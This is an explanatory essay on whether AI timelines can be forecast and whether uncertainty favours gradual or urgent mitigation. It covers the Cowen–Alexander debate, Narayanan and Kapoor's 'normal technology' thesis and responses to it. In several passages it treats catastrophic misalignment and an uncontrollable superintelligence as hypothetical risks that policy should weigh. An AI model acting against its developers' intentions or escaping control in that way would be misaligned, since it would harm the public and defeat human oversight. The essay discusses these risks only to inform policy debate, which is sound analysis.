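# Can AI timelines be forecast beyond a decade, and does uncertainty about them justify gradual mitigation?

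## The question and the 2023 exchange between Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that could change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Researchers disagree about the date by decades, and governments must decide how to address the possible harms before anyone knows who is right. Some people conclude from the uncertainty that policy should proceed by small, reversible steps. Others see the same uncertainty as a reason to act now, because leading researchers think transformative AI may come within years.

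People often quote a timeline as a single year, usually the median date, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters, Anna and Ben, write down the following dates.

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by (median) | 90% likely by | Length of 80% interval |
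|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2029 | 2040 | 2090 | 61 years |
| Ben | 2036 | 2040 | 2046 | 10 years |

Anna's and Ben's medians agree, but Anna thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive in the next three years as Ben thinks it is in the next ten. She also leaves a one-in-ten chance that it comes after 2090 or never. The median leaves out most of what an official needs to know when planning a measure that takes five years to set up.

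A figure such as 10% can also be based on very different kinds of evidence. An insurer with a million customers aged forty faces ordinary risk. It cannot say which of them will die this year, but mortality tables show roughly how many will, and a rival with the same tables will reach about the same number. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would give them. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty in a similar sense, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they cannot. Anna and Ben can each state a timeline under deep uncertainty, but they have nothing like a mortality table that would require one of them to change their estimate.

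People may be uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive or about what it will do once it is here. The March 2023 exchange between the bloggers Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander was mostly about the consequences, but it produced the vocabulary that people now use for both questions.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He began by observing that most living Americans have known only a world with American dominance abroad and no truly radical technological change. He thought AI was about to bring such change, and that American dominance was also under strain.

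Cowen argued from history that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea it would lead to the scientific revolution, the Wars of Religion, and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw its effects either. In his view, people can imperfectly predict the short-term results of such technologies, but not the medium-term or long-term ones. He therefore declined to argue on their own terms with people who predicted a high risk of extinction from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across intellectual work). He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many.

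Cowen also argued that people who debate an unknown future for years will find ruin more and more convincing, for reasons that have little to do with its probability. Destroying is easier than creating, he reasoned, so a story of ruin is shorter and easier to tell than one in which a transformed society holds together. If he is right, that is a reason to discount the confidence of the people who have thought longest about AI risk. But he offered no evidence for the effect and did not estimate its size.

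Cowen also anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane while radically uncertain whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm of recent decades will end anyway, "probably pretty soon", and people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI. He therefore focused on whether they would get something in return, and he expected immense benefits from making intelligence more freely available, including help against other existential risks. His other reasons for advising people to "take the plunge" were that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and saw no prospect of international agreement.

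Cowen expected radical change soon and was not arguing that transformative AI is far off. He professed ignorance only about where the change would lead, yet he also predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the medium term, that prediction needs another basis, and the only one he gave was that earlier technologies had turned out well.

### Alexander's starship

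Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about statistics, medicine and AI, replied within three days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. He used "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to name the inference "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine". He wrote that people had applied this reasoning to AI timelines for years, and then progress after 2017 outran most expectations. Events sometimes happen soon even when nobody can predict their timing.

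Alexander tested Cowen's reasoning on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody has met aliens before or knows what these want, so the situation is extremely uncertain, yet few people would conclude that the ship is harmless. If ignorance alone were reassuring, it should reassure people here too. The example works because it isolates ignorance from the other considerations in Cowen's argument, such as the precedent of the printing press and the expected benefits of AI.

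He then said that he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and tried three.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence the estimated risk from AI should stay near that low base rate. Alexander objected that a base rate depends on which class of events one counts. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times in human evolution, he wrote, a more intelligent species has followed an older one and wiped it out, which suggests about 100%. The second count is loose, since no early human species designed its successor and the extinctions may have had other causes. His objection still holds, because AI resembles an invention in some respects and a successor species in others. But he did not say how to weigh the two resemblances, so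 his objection gives a reason to reject Cowen's low estimate without providing another.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of very many possible futures, so its probability must be small. In response, Alexander listed what the starship's crew might be doing. They might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium for the journey home, make converts to their religion or settle on Venus, or they might be long dead. If a hundred such possibilities are weighted equally, "the aliens kill all humans" gets 1%, and a more inventive author could push it below 0.5% by adding more. But thinking of another harmless story does not reduce the danger. Counting works only when the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, and nothing ensures that they are. Cowen may well be right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but this does not show that extinction is unlikely.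 If a hundred scenarios had a 1% chance each, and thirty-three of them ended in extinction, the risk would be 33%. However, Alexander's objection does not address Cowen's separate claim about the appeal of stories about ruin, and it gives no better way of dividing the future into scenarios.

On the remaining reading, a claim that nobody has proved gets a probability of zero. Alexander compared this with the start of the Covid pandemic. As he told it, doctors found no study of whether the new virus spread between people, so they announced that there was no evidence that it did and resisted quarantine, though they also had no evidence that it did not. He argued that when proof is missing in both directions, a person has to make a best guess, usually from a base rate. For example, most substances do not cure cancer, so an untested drug probably does not. This is sound advice for drugs, but applying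 it to AI requires choosing a base rate, which Alexander had just described as no easier than any other way of thinking about the problem.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, without deriving the figure in his post, and asked for Cowen's estimate. He said Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, the 5–10% that he attributed to the median AI researcher in a survey, or 1%. He added that someone totally uncertain about a statement should assign it a 50% probability, and that anyone who prefers another figure should offer a specific argument for it.

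### What each left unanswered

Cowen called Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) on 30 March. He wrote that Alexander had ignored China, historical reasoning, Knightian uncertainty, the point that "this is all happening anyway", and the idea that nobody can make AI safer before seeing more of the progress. Alexander responded, and told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that part of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood Cowen's original post.

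Cowen's complaint has some force. He never wrote that everything would be fine, and he expected a large absolute amount of bad disruption. Alexander quoted him at length but left out the passage on stasis, and his reply does not address it. That passage matters because, if the calm is ending regardless, people should weigh the dangers of going ahead with AI against those of other turbulent futures, rather than against a safe alternative.

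The no-stasis argument does not support everything Cowen concluded from it. A society that cannot avoid change may still be able to choose its speed and the checks on it. To rule that out, Cowen needs his further claims that the new language models are popular and cheap to run, that many institutions already have them, that officials in Washington feel little alarm, and that the Chips Act, a 2022 American law that mainly subsidises domestic chip-making, is unlikely to change much what China can do in the medium term. He made these claims in a few lines of his rejoinder, and each is about politics or markets and could turn out false. Alexander touched on whether AI could be slowed only in a closing joke that American society excels at strangling innovation and had finally met a problem that called for the talent. The joke implies that obstruction is possible, but he did not argue for it.

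Alexander's complaint also holds, since Cowen gave no probability. Some days later, Cowen instead asked on Marginal Revolution (2023) for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is high. He reasoned that if the chance were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, though he conceded that the lack of such a paper did not make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in a comment that Cowen then published. Ngo thought a formal model would not clarify much, because most people who found the danger credible would agree that investigating it should be a key priority, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. That may be enough to justify research, which is cheap and restricts nobody, but a government considering a costly ban would want to know whether the risk was closer to 10% or 90%.

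The exchange also contains no proposal for gradual mitigation, meaning small, correctable measures that people strengthen as evidence comes in. Cowen did support work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and he had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In April he wrote that he was "all for" funding AI safety, but added that interest in safety depends on progress in AI. However, his call to take the plunge implies going ahead all at once, and he neither set out a sequence of measures nor named evidence that would lead him to tighten them. The closest he came to a gradual policy was a single rhetorical question implying that safety fixes must wait for more progress.

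### From the fallacy to the safe uncertainty argument

According to the safe uncertainty argument, deep uncertainty about future AI justifies small, incremental measures rather than urgent or drastic ones. This is a conclusion about policy, so people who accept it can still believe that the outcome might be terrible. People who commit the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy instead conclude that the outcome will be good because nobody knows what will happen. Those who make the safe uncertainty argument reason that when nobody can say which danger is coming, or when, a large measure may cost a great deal and miss its target, while a small one leaves room for correction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a policy of this kind.

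Alexander's starship does not refute them. Ignoring the ship would be foolish, but ignorance about its crew is also a reason not to open fire, since that could start a war with visitors who only wanted uranium. Between those extremes, people could train telescopes on it, try to make radio contact, store food or dig shelters. Which of these makes sense depends mainly on how soon the ship might arrive and how long the shelters take to dig, and calling the situation "uncertain" specifies neither. If the shelters take five years and the ship may be here in three, a plan to watch first and dig later has a serious flaw, even if each step is modest and reversible.

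So the safe uncertainty argument needs two premises that the fallacy does not. Useful evidence has to appear before the worst of the harm, and institutions have to be able to strengthen their measures quickly once it does. If either premise is false, small steps may be correctable in principle but still come too late. The argument can be wrong, but showing that requires facts about AI and institutions that Alexander's thought experiment does not include.

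### When to start and how restrictive to be

People who contrast "gradual" with "urgent" measures often confuse when to start with how far to restrict what people may do. The most visible proposals of March 2023 made this easy to do because they were both early and drastic. An open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, proposed airstrikes on data centres that defied a ban. But mild measures can also start early, and drastic ones can start late.

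| | Mild | Drastic |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Grants for alignment research; a duty on developers to report accidents | A pause in training before any catastrophe has occurred |
| Late | Labels for AI-made images after such images have become common | An emergency shutdown of data centres after a catastrophe |

Several governments responded to Covid both late and drastically. They did little in January and February 2020, then closed schools and businesses in March. Acting late does not guarantee a mild response, and the delay may make drastic measures necessary.

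A measure can also be early and large without restricting anyone. One example is Project Next Gen, a taxpayer-funded American programme of more than $5 billion for new coronavirus vaccines and treatments. Marginal Revolution carried a report on it in April 2023. The programme was partly meant to protect against other coronaviruses that might threaten people later. That part fits the definition of urgent mitigation, which means starting now, and at scale, on measures against harms not yet observed.

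Much of Cowen's resistance is to restrictions. In a May 2023 podcast, EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. This is a reason to ask for more evidence before a ban, but not to postpone research grants, and he had already made some. One can consistently hold that uncertainty about timelines favours starting some measures early and holding back on others.

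Whether that uncertainty justifies gradual mitigation depends on four questions. How far ahead are forecasts of AI informative? How much probability should we assign to the near years when nobody knows the date, and how much should leading researchers' short timelines raise it? Is uncertainty a reason to wait until people know more, or to act before they do, given what each measure costs and how hard it is to undo? Would warnings come early enough for people to build the protections that a gradual policy leaves for later?

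## The case for gradual mitigation

The idea that governments should move in small, correctable steps when they cannot foresee the results is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted piecemeal with utopian social engineering. A utopian planner rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, and if the result is bad, so much has changed at once that nobody can tell which change caused it. A piecemeal engineer changes one institution to address a pressing evil, compares the result with what she expected, and corrects her mistakes before going on.

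The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials mostly work this way already, and for good reason. Nobody can rank every value and trace every consequence of a policy in advance, so administrators compare a few options that differ only slightly from current practice. They can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose, and Lindblom treated such agreement as the practical test of a good one.

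In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early on, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and he advised choosing technologies and policies that are cheap to correct. Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing a danger, from resilience, which is coping with dangers once they appear. Anticipation works for dangers that people understand well. Otherwise it means spending money on guesses, and a town that spends its whole budget on a flood wall has nothing left to deal with a fire.

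Collingridge's dilemma also points to a risk of gradual mitigation. If policymakers wait for evidence of harm, and it appears only after hospitals and banks depend on a technology, the small correction they planned may no longer be possible.

### The argument in outline

The most developed case for such a policy on AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. They expect it to transform society as a tool that people can keep under control, not as an autonomous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). The policy argument in the essay's fourth part, together with the forecast they defend earlier, runs roughly as follows.

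1. People who see AI as a tool and people who expect a superintelligence will go on disagreeing, and evidence is unlikely to bring them together.
2. Nobody can derive the probability of an AI catastrophe from a record of similar events or from a precise model, so governments cannot settle the matter by calculation.
3. Some measures against the dangers that one side fears make the other side's dangers worse.
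4. Governments should therefore prefer measures that still help, or at least do no harm, if the beliefs behind them prove false. They should avoid restricting freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject.
5. Most measures that build resilience pass this test, and measures that confine powerful AI to a few organisations fail it.
6. AI will change the economy and society over decades, so institutions will have time to learn.

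Proponents of gradual mitigation conclude that governments should build resilience and gather evidence now, reject drastic restrictions, and stay ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Resilience here means a society's capacity to limit and recover from harm, whatever the source.

### Why compromise between the two camps fails

Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving two opposing camps half of what each wants, a politician's instinctive response to disagreement, is unlikely to work for AI. Their main example is nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might license the companies that build it, control exports of the hardware, or forbid open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

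If a superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation looks attractive, because a government can watch five laboratories more easily than five thousand. If AI is an ordinary technology, the same policy leaves the market to a few firms. Many applications then run on the same model, so one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. By contrast, publishing models openly spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but if superintelligence is possible, it may give everyone access to an uncontrollable system.

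Scott Alexander disputed this picture in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply for the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group that expects transformative AI within about two to ten years. He wrote that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. Proposals mostly regulate those companies or seek treaties between countries, and many exempt open-source projects. A rule that slows the largest firms could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger from a superintelligence. If so, the two camps' aims conflict less often than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But some conflict remains, because regulators who exempt open models will have to address them once they become as capable as the models the rules were first meant to control.

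Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to weigh costs against probabilities, because they think estimates of AI risk have no reliable basis. Instead of compromise or calculation, they offer two rules. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. Robustness means preferring policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their key assumptions are wrong.

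A grant to study AI accidents costs taxpayers a little and forbids nothing, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still accept it. Requiring a licence to develop AI models restricts what people may do, and the state owes them a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the fight over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Some of its opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates for progress who, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, mostly thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share.

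Alexander replied that the pluralist rule would also exclude policies that Narayanan and Kapoor support. They want governments to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, and reasonable people also dispute how to define and prevent that. They could answer that laws against discrimination already have broad support. But the rule would then depend on how many people currently agree about a danger, and agreement can lag far behind the danger itself. The robustness rule is stronger because it judges a measure by the effects it would have if its supporters were wrong.

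### Evidence as a goal of policy

The disagreement may block action, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing it as a goal in its own right, rather than leave the task to experts. They note that researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so its content depends on what journalists chose to cover. Governments could pay for systematic research, require companies to disclose how people use their systems and how those systems fail, and fund joint studies by researchers who hold opposing views.

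They would also judge every other AI policy partly by the evidence it produces. This standard does not always favor one policy. Open models let more researchers study the risks, but a company can more easily monitor what users do with a model it keeps on its own servers.

The emphasis on evidence rests partly on what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected imprecise measurements, and further observation resolved the question. The chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, depends on events that have not happened yet, so more observation will do little to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users, in the same class as the asteroid, because the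 true risk may be zero and research may reveal whether it is.

Alexander found the distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. And the danger from AI depends partly on future events, such as what companies decide to build. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post criticising Narayanan and Kapoor, also puts AI closer to nuclear war than to the asteroid.

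Alexander is probably right that the difference is one of degree, but the case for research does not depend on that difference. A harder problem is that researchers can test only the models that exist, and a much more capable later model may behave differently, whereas astronomers could observe the actual asteroid that might hit the Earth.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor took their account of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways of governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm before it happens, while liability and resilience deal with it afterwards. Marchant and Stevens thought the first two poorly suited to AI, because people can rarely identify its risks before anyone uses it. Under liability, courts may struggle to establish what caused the damage. Resilience also requires a society to act before the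 harm, so that it suffers less when the harm comes.

| Group | Examples | When the authors expect it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Whatever AI becomes |
| Building the capacity to defend and to govern | Research on AI risks; transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems; more technical experts in government; international cooperation | Whatever AI becomes |
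| Defending against AI risks directly | Early warning systems; duties to report accidents; protection for whistleblowers and researchers; incentives for software makers to use AI in defence | Whatever AI becomes |
| Spreading access and authority | Open model releases; AI tools for all defenders; several regulators instead of one | If AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control |

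Phishing shows why Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences outside the AI model. An attacker can ask a model to write a friendly email to a company's employee without revealing that he will use it to steal passwords. A marketer could make the same request, so a model that refused it would also turn away honest customers. But an email filter, a browser that blocks fake websites and a trained employee can each stop the attack, and they work equally well if a human wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat biological weapons in the same way, by controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment.

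The AI Futures Project accepts such defences while AI is close to human ability, since they buy time for better ones. Alexander compared using them against a superintelligence to using a good password against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies use passwords too, but they also take great care to ensure that their own staff are not working for the enemy. He wanted the equivalent for AI, which is to ensure that the system has no goal of attacking anyone. The first three groups are compatible with this, and the second includes money for research that could help. The disagreement is over which approach to rely on, and it depends on how capable AI will become.

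Alexander also questioned whether spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. For example, a government can tighten sanctions on foreign terrorist groups after an attack more quickly if money moves through a few large banks than if it moves through thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a real drawback of decentralisation, but it applies only to responses that a central authority has to carry out, and not, for instance, to hospitals repairing their own software after a cyberattack.

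The legal scholar Paul Ohm broadly sides with Narayanan and Kapoor, but in a June 2026 review for the online law journal Jotwell, he wrote that they rely too much on resilience as a catch-all. He thinks runaway harm is likely mainly because a few investors would profit from it, and he would rather confront their power directly. On this view, the measures in the table should restrict companies more, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

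### Extraordinary intervention

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* what would follow if the normal-technology view were wrong. He praised the original essay and agreed that the economy so far fits it. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. But he took seriously the possibility of AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He was especially worried about AI's usefulness in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and about abilities that surprise even the developers. If AI is abnormal in this way, he argued, government has to make extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling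 products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three criteria for it.

- The measure is precautionary. It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated it, and it is more extraordinary still if a milder alternative exists.
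- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. For example, a limit on what AI companies may release falls on the makers of a tool and on its honest users, and not on the criminal who would misuse it.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. By this standard, they rate voluntary testing before release as relatively mild, and even useful if it gives defenders time to prepare. Export controls on chips are modest. A licence for every new model, imposed by executive order, would have all three.

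The second mark fits some dangers better than others. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the terrorist is responsible, and the company is at most a careless supplier. But misalignment, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain it, involves no user with bad intentions. If a company's own system caused a disaster nobody asked for, the company would be the obvious party to restrict, so a rule aimed at it would not be extraordinary in this respect.

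Advocates of gradual mitigation cite encryption as their main precedent. The American government once feared that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It controlled exports of the software, proposed that every product contain a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. If the government had succeeded, it would have blocked one of the best defences of the internet age to prevent its misuse.

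The precedent shows that officials can badly misjudge a dual-use technology. It gives less guidance on a technology whose worst misuse might kill millions, because private messages between criminals are a far smaller danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a counterexample, in which Americans accepted a lasting expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude only that restriction should not be the automatic response.

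### How much time restriction would buy

They also doubt that restricting access would achieve much. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI are widely known, and they think a determined state can match the leading models within months. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. If a policy can delay the spread of a capability only that long, the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having it.

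Narayanan and Kapoor give no measurements for these figures. Their estimate of the public gap also applies to a world in which companies publish strong models and sell access to stronger ones. They acknowledge that a government that restricted both might widen the gap. They object that such a regime would give the state continuing control over what people may build and publish, that rivals abroad would constantly erode it, and that the next powerful technology would prompt demands for more. So the claim about months is strongest against moderate restrictions such as chip controls, while the argument against severe ones is mostly about liberty and enforcement.

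Even a few months can matter to someone repairing a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but regard it as no substitute for the repairs. The history of computer security supports this view. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and although anyone could download them, they became standard tools for defenders. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, attackers had such a large advantage early on that fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies will be at real risk.

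### Why this is not a policy of doing nothing

They propose a long list of work to begin immediately. Experts with AI tools should attack the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids to find weaknesses before attackers do. Governments should reward people who report flaws in systems both inside and outside the technology industry. Companies that make synthetic DNA should screen their orders better, and trusted scientists should try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that the authorities learn where the controls fail. Much of this mitigation is urgent, but the overall position is gradual because of its attitude to restriction.

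By this standard, Narayanan and Kapoor find governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on steps that both camps support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They argue that resilience requires legislation, spending and cooperation among many agencies, and that decades of accumulated procedure have left Washington bad at all three. A president, however, can act alone to restrict a company, and such restrictions are also satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that created the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments keep neglecting resilience, events will force them into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

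On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and that resilience is the most neglected defence and has to become central. Change on that scale is in tension with Popper's advice to alter one institution at a time.

A weakness in the case for gradual mitigation is that it depends on institutions that can tighten measures quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an American government that struggles to take even uncontroversial steps, and they infer that it should get better at ordinary policymaking. One could also infer that a plan relying on quick adjustment later is unsafe until the government improves.

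### Alexander on ignored and distant dangers

Alexander's most serious charge was that Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. They had called catastrophic misalignment speculative, and he took this as advice to give it low priority. He again drew on the early days of Covid, citing a column Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who found the worst outcomes unlikely because the world does not usually change so fast. Cowen was unsure which group was wiser but was growing more concerned. Alexander thought the conditions for a pandemic were already visible, and that this was reason enough to act. He anticipated the complaint that he had picked a scare that came true and left out those that did not, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. He replied that he asked only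 for the best available judgement in each case.

The charge is unfair as a description of Narayanan and Kapoor's whole policy. They propose early warning systems and more research on risks, which they would have no reason to do if they were certain that AI was safe. In a 2026 *Persuasion* interview, "Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary", Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people study them. But the charge has more force against the fourth group of measures, where they recommend a step that could be dangerous by their own analysis.

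Alexander also objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's reluctance to plan for the more distant future. They wrote that a thoughtful person at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They likewise see no need to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than today but still under human control. Alexander guessed from the comparison that they were putting off a problem 50 to 100 years away, and argued that delay would be a mistake even on that timescale. He listed four cases where people now wish an earlier generation had acted: nuclear power as a response to climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities.

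In all four, earlier generations could have described the problem fairly accurately and knew what would help. Ohm reads the normal-technology argument as denying this about AI, so that whatever lawmakers did today about a future superintelligence would aim at the wrong target. That is plausible for detailed technical rules, but a capable regulator or a corps of trained inspectors can be assigned to problems that nobody has identified yet. Narayanan and Kapoor support that kind of preparation, so the two sides differ less on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

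### Uncertainty or a forecast of slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on a confident view of the pace of change as well as on uncertainty about the future. They present their scenario as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it, and they reject a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly surpasses humans. Narayanan told Persuasion that the effects will take "a period of decades, not months or years". The main reason is that organisations have to rebuild themselves before a technology changes much. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity, because factory owners had yet to redesign their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI would face this kind of delay even if laboratories improved it arbitrarily fast.

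According to a later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the thesis is "a very weak claim", and its core is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not a particular prediction about results. Many people could accept that account. But the weaker the claim, the less it supports rejecting nonproliferation, because that rejection requires the stronger view that no superintelligence will arrive before society is ready.

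The first three groups of resilience measures don't depend on a forecast. A hospital with secure computers is better off whether transformative AI comes in 2029, in 2070 or never. Alexander counted the two authors as "75% allies" largely because of policies like these. Promoting open models does depend on the forecast. By the authors' own account, it might help release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong, so it fails the robustness rule. They recommend it "cautiously", together with a readiness to change course. They rely on that readiness more here than for any other policy, but it is least useful here because nobody can recall an open model once people around the world have copied it.

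Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without the slow work of changing an organisation, so their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Alexander made a related argument that the speed of adoption in general depends on the boldest users, not on cautious ones such as hospitals. The users who matter most in his group's scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and the laboratories already use their own models to do research. If he is right, the history of factory electrification is a poor guide to how much time remains.

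Ohm defended the forecast by placing the burden of proof on those who claim that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that, taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out any change greater than those of the past. A burden of proof can settle who wins an unresolved debate, but a government deciding what to do in the meantime also has to consider how much harm would result from being wrong in each direction.

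One version of the argument does not depend on slow change. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, was the main staff author of the American government's AI Action Plan, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he guessed that transformative AI would first appear between 2029 and 2035, and said he would not be very surprised if it came much sooner. He nonetheless opposed SB 1047 in 2024. He suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cybersecurity dangers, but was not confident enough of the timing or nature of the threat to support a law with real drawbacks. He argued that regulation is hard to reverse and fixes the assumptions of the time when it is written. SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by the computing power used to train them, and Ball thought that this threshold was out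 of date before Newsom vetoed the bill.

Ball also named the evidence that would change his mind, which Cowen had not done. He said in 2024 that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning, catch their own errors and backtrack. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, he decided within weeks that this had happened. A year later he supported SB 53, California's successor to the vetoed bill. Gradual mitigation worked here roughly as its defenders describe it. His other proposals, which he calls "no regrets" policies, resemble the first three groups in the table.

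Ball thinks transformative AI may be close, so he cannot rely on decades of adjustment. His approach depends on signs of danger appearing early and legislators responding to them quickly. A reader commenting on his essay asked whether caution also commits a country to a path, that of inaction during the years that matter most. The reader added that Ball himself expects the politics of AI to grow coarser and more populist, so a sensible law may be harder to pass by the time everyone is sure it is needed.

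## The case that uncertainty calls for urgency

People who call for urgent mitigation mostly accept that nobody can predict the year transformative AI will arrive. They think this uncertainty is a reason to hurry, and their argument has four premises.

1. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Informed people give the next few years a substantial probability.
3. Protective measures have long lead times. A measure's lead time runs from the decision to take it to the day it works.
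4. Some of the harm would be permanent.

They conclude that governments and companies should start now.

Anna, the imaginary forecaster who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040, shows how the premises combine. Suppose an inspectorate for AI laboratories takes five years to set up. Inspectors start work in 2031 if a government begins in 2026, or in 2035 if it waits until 2030 for better evidence. If Anna spreads her probability evenly between her two dates, there is about a 15% chance that transformative AI arrives during those four extra years without inspectors. She might accept that chance in return for a better-designed inspectorate if the harm were temporary, but a better design would come too late to help if the harm were permanent. Ben, who put only 10% on arrival by 2036, would see less risk in the same delay.

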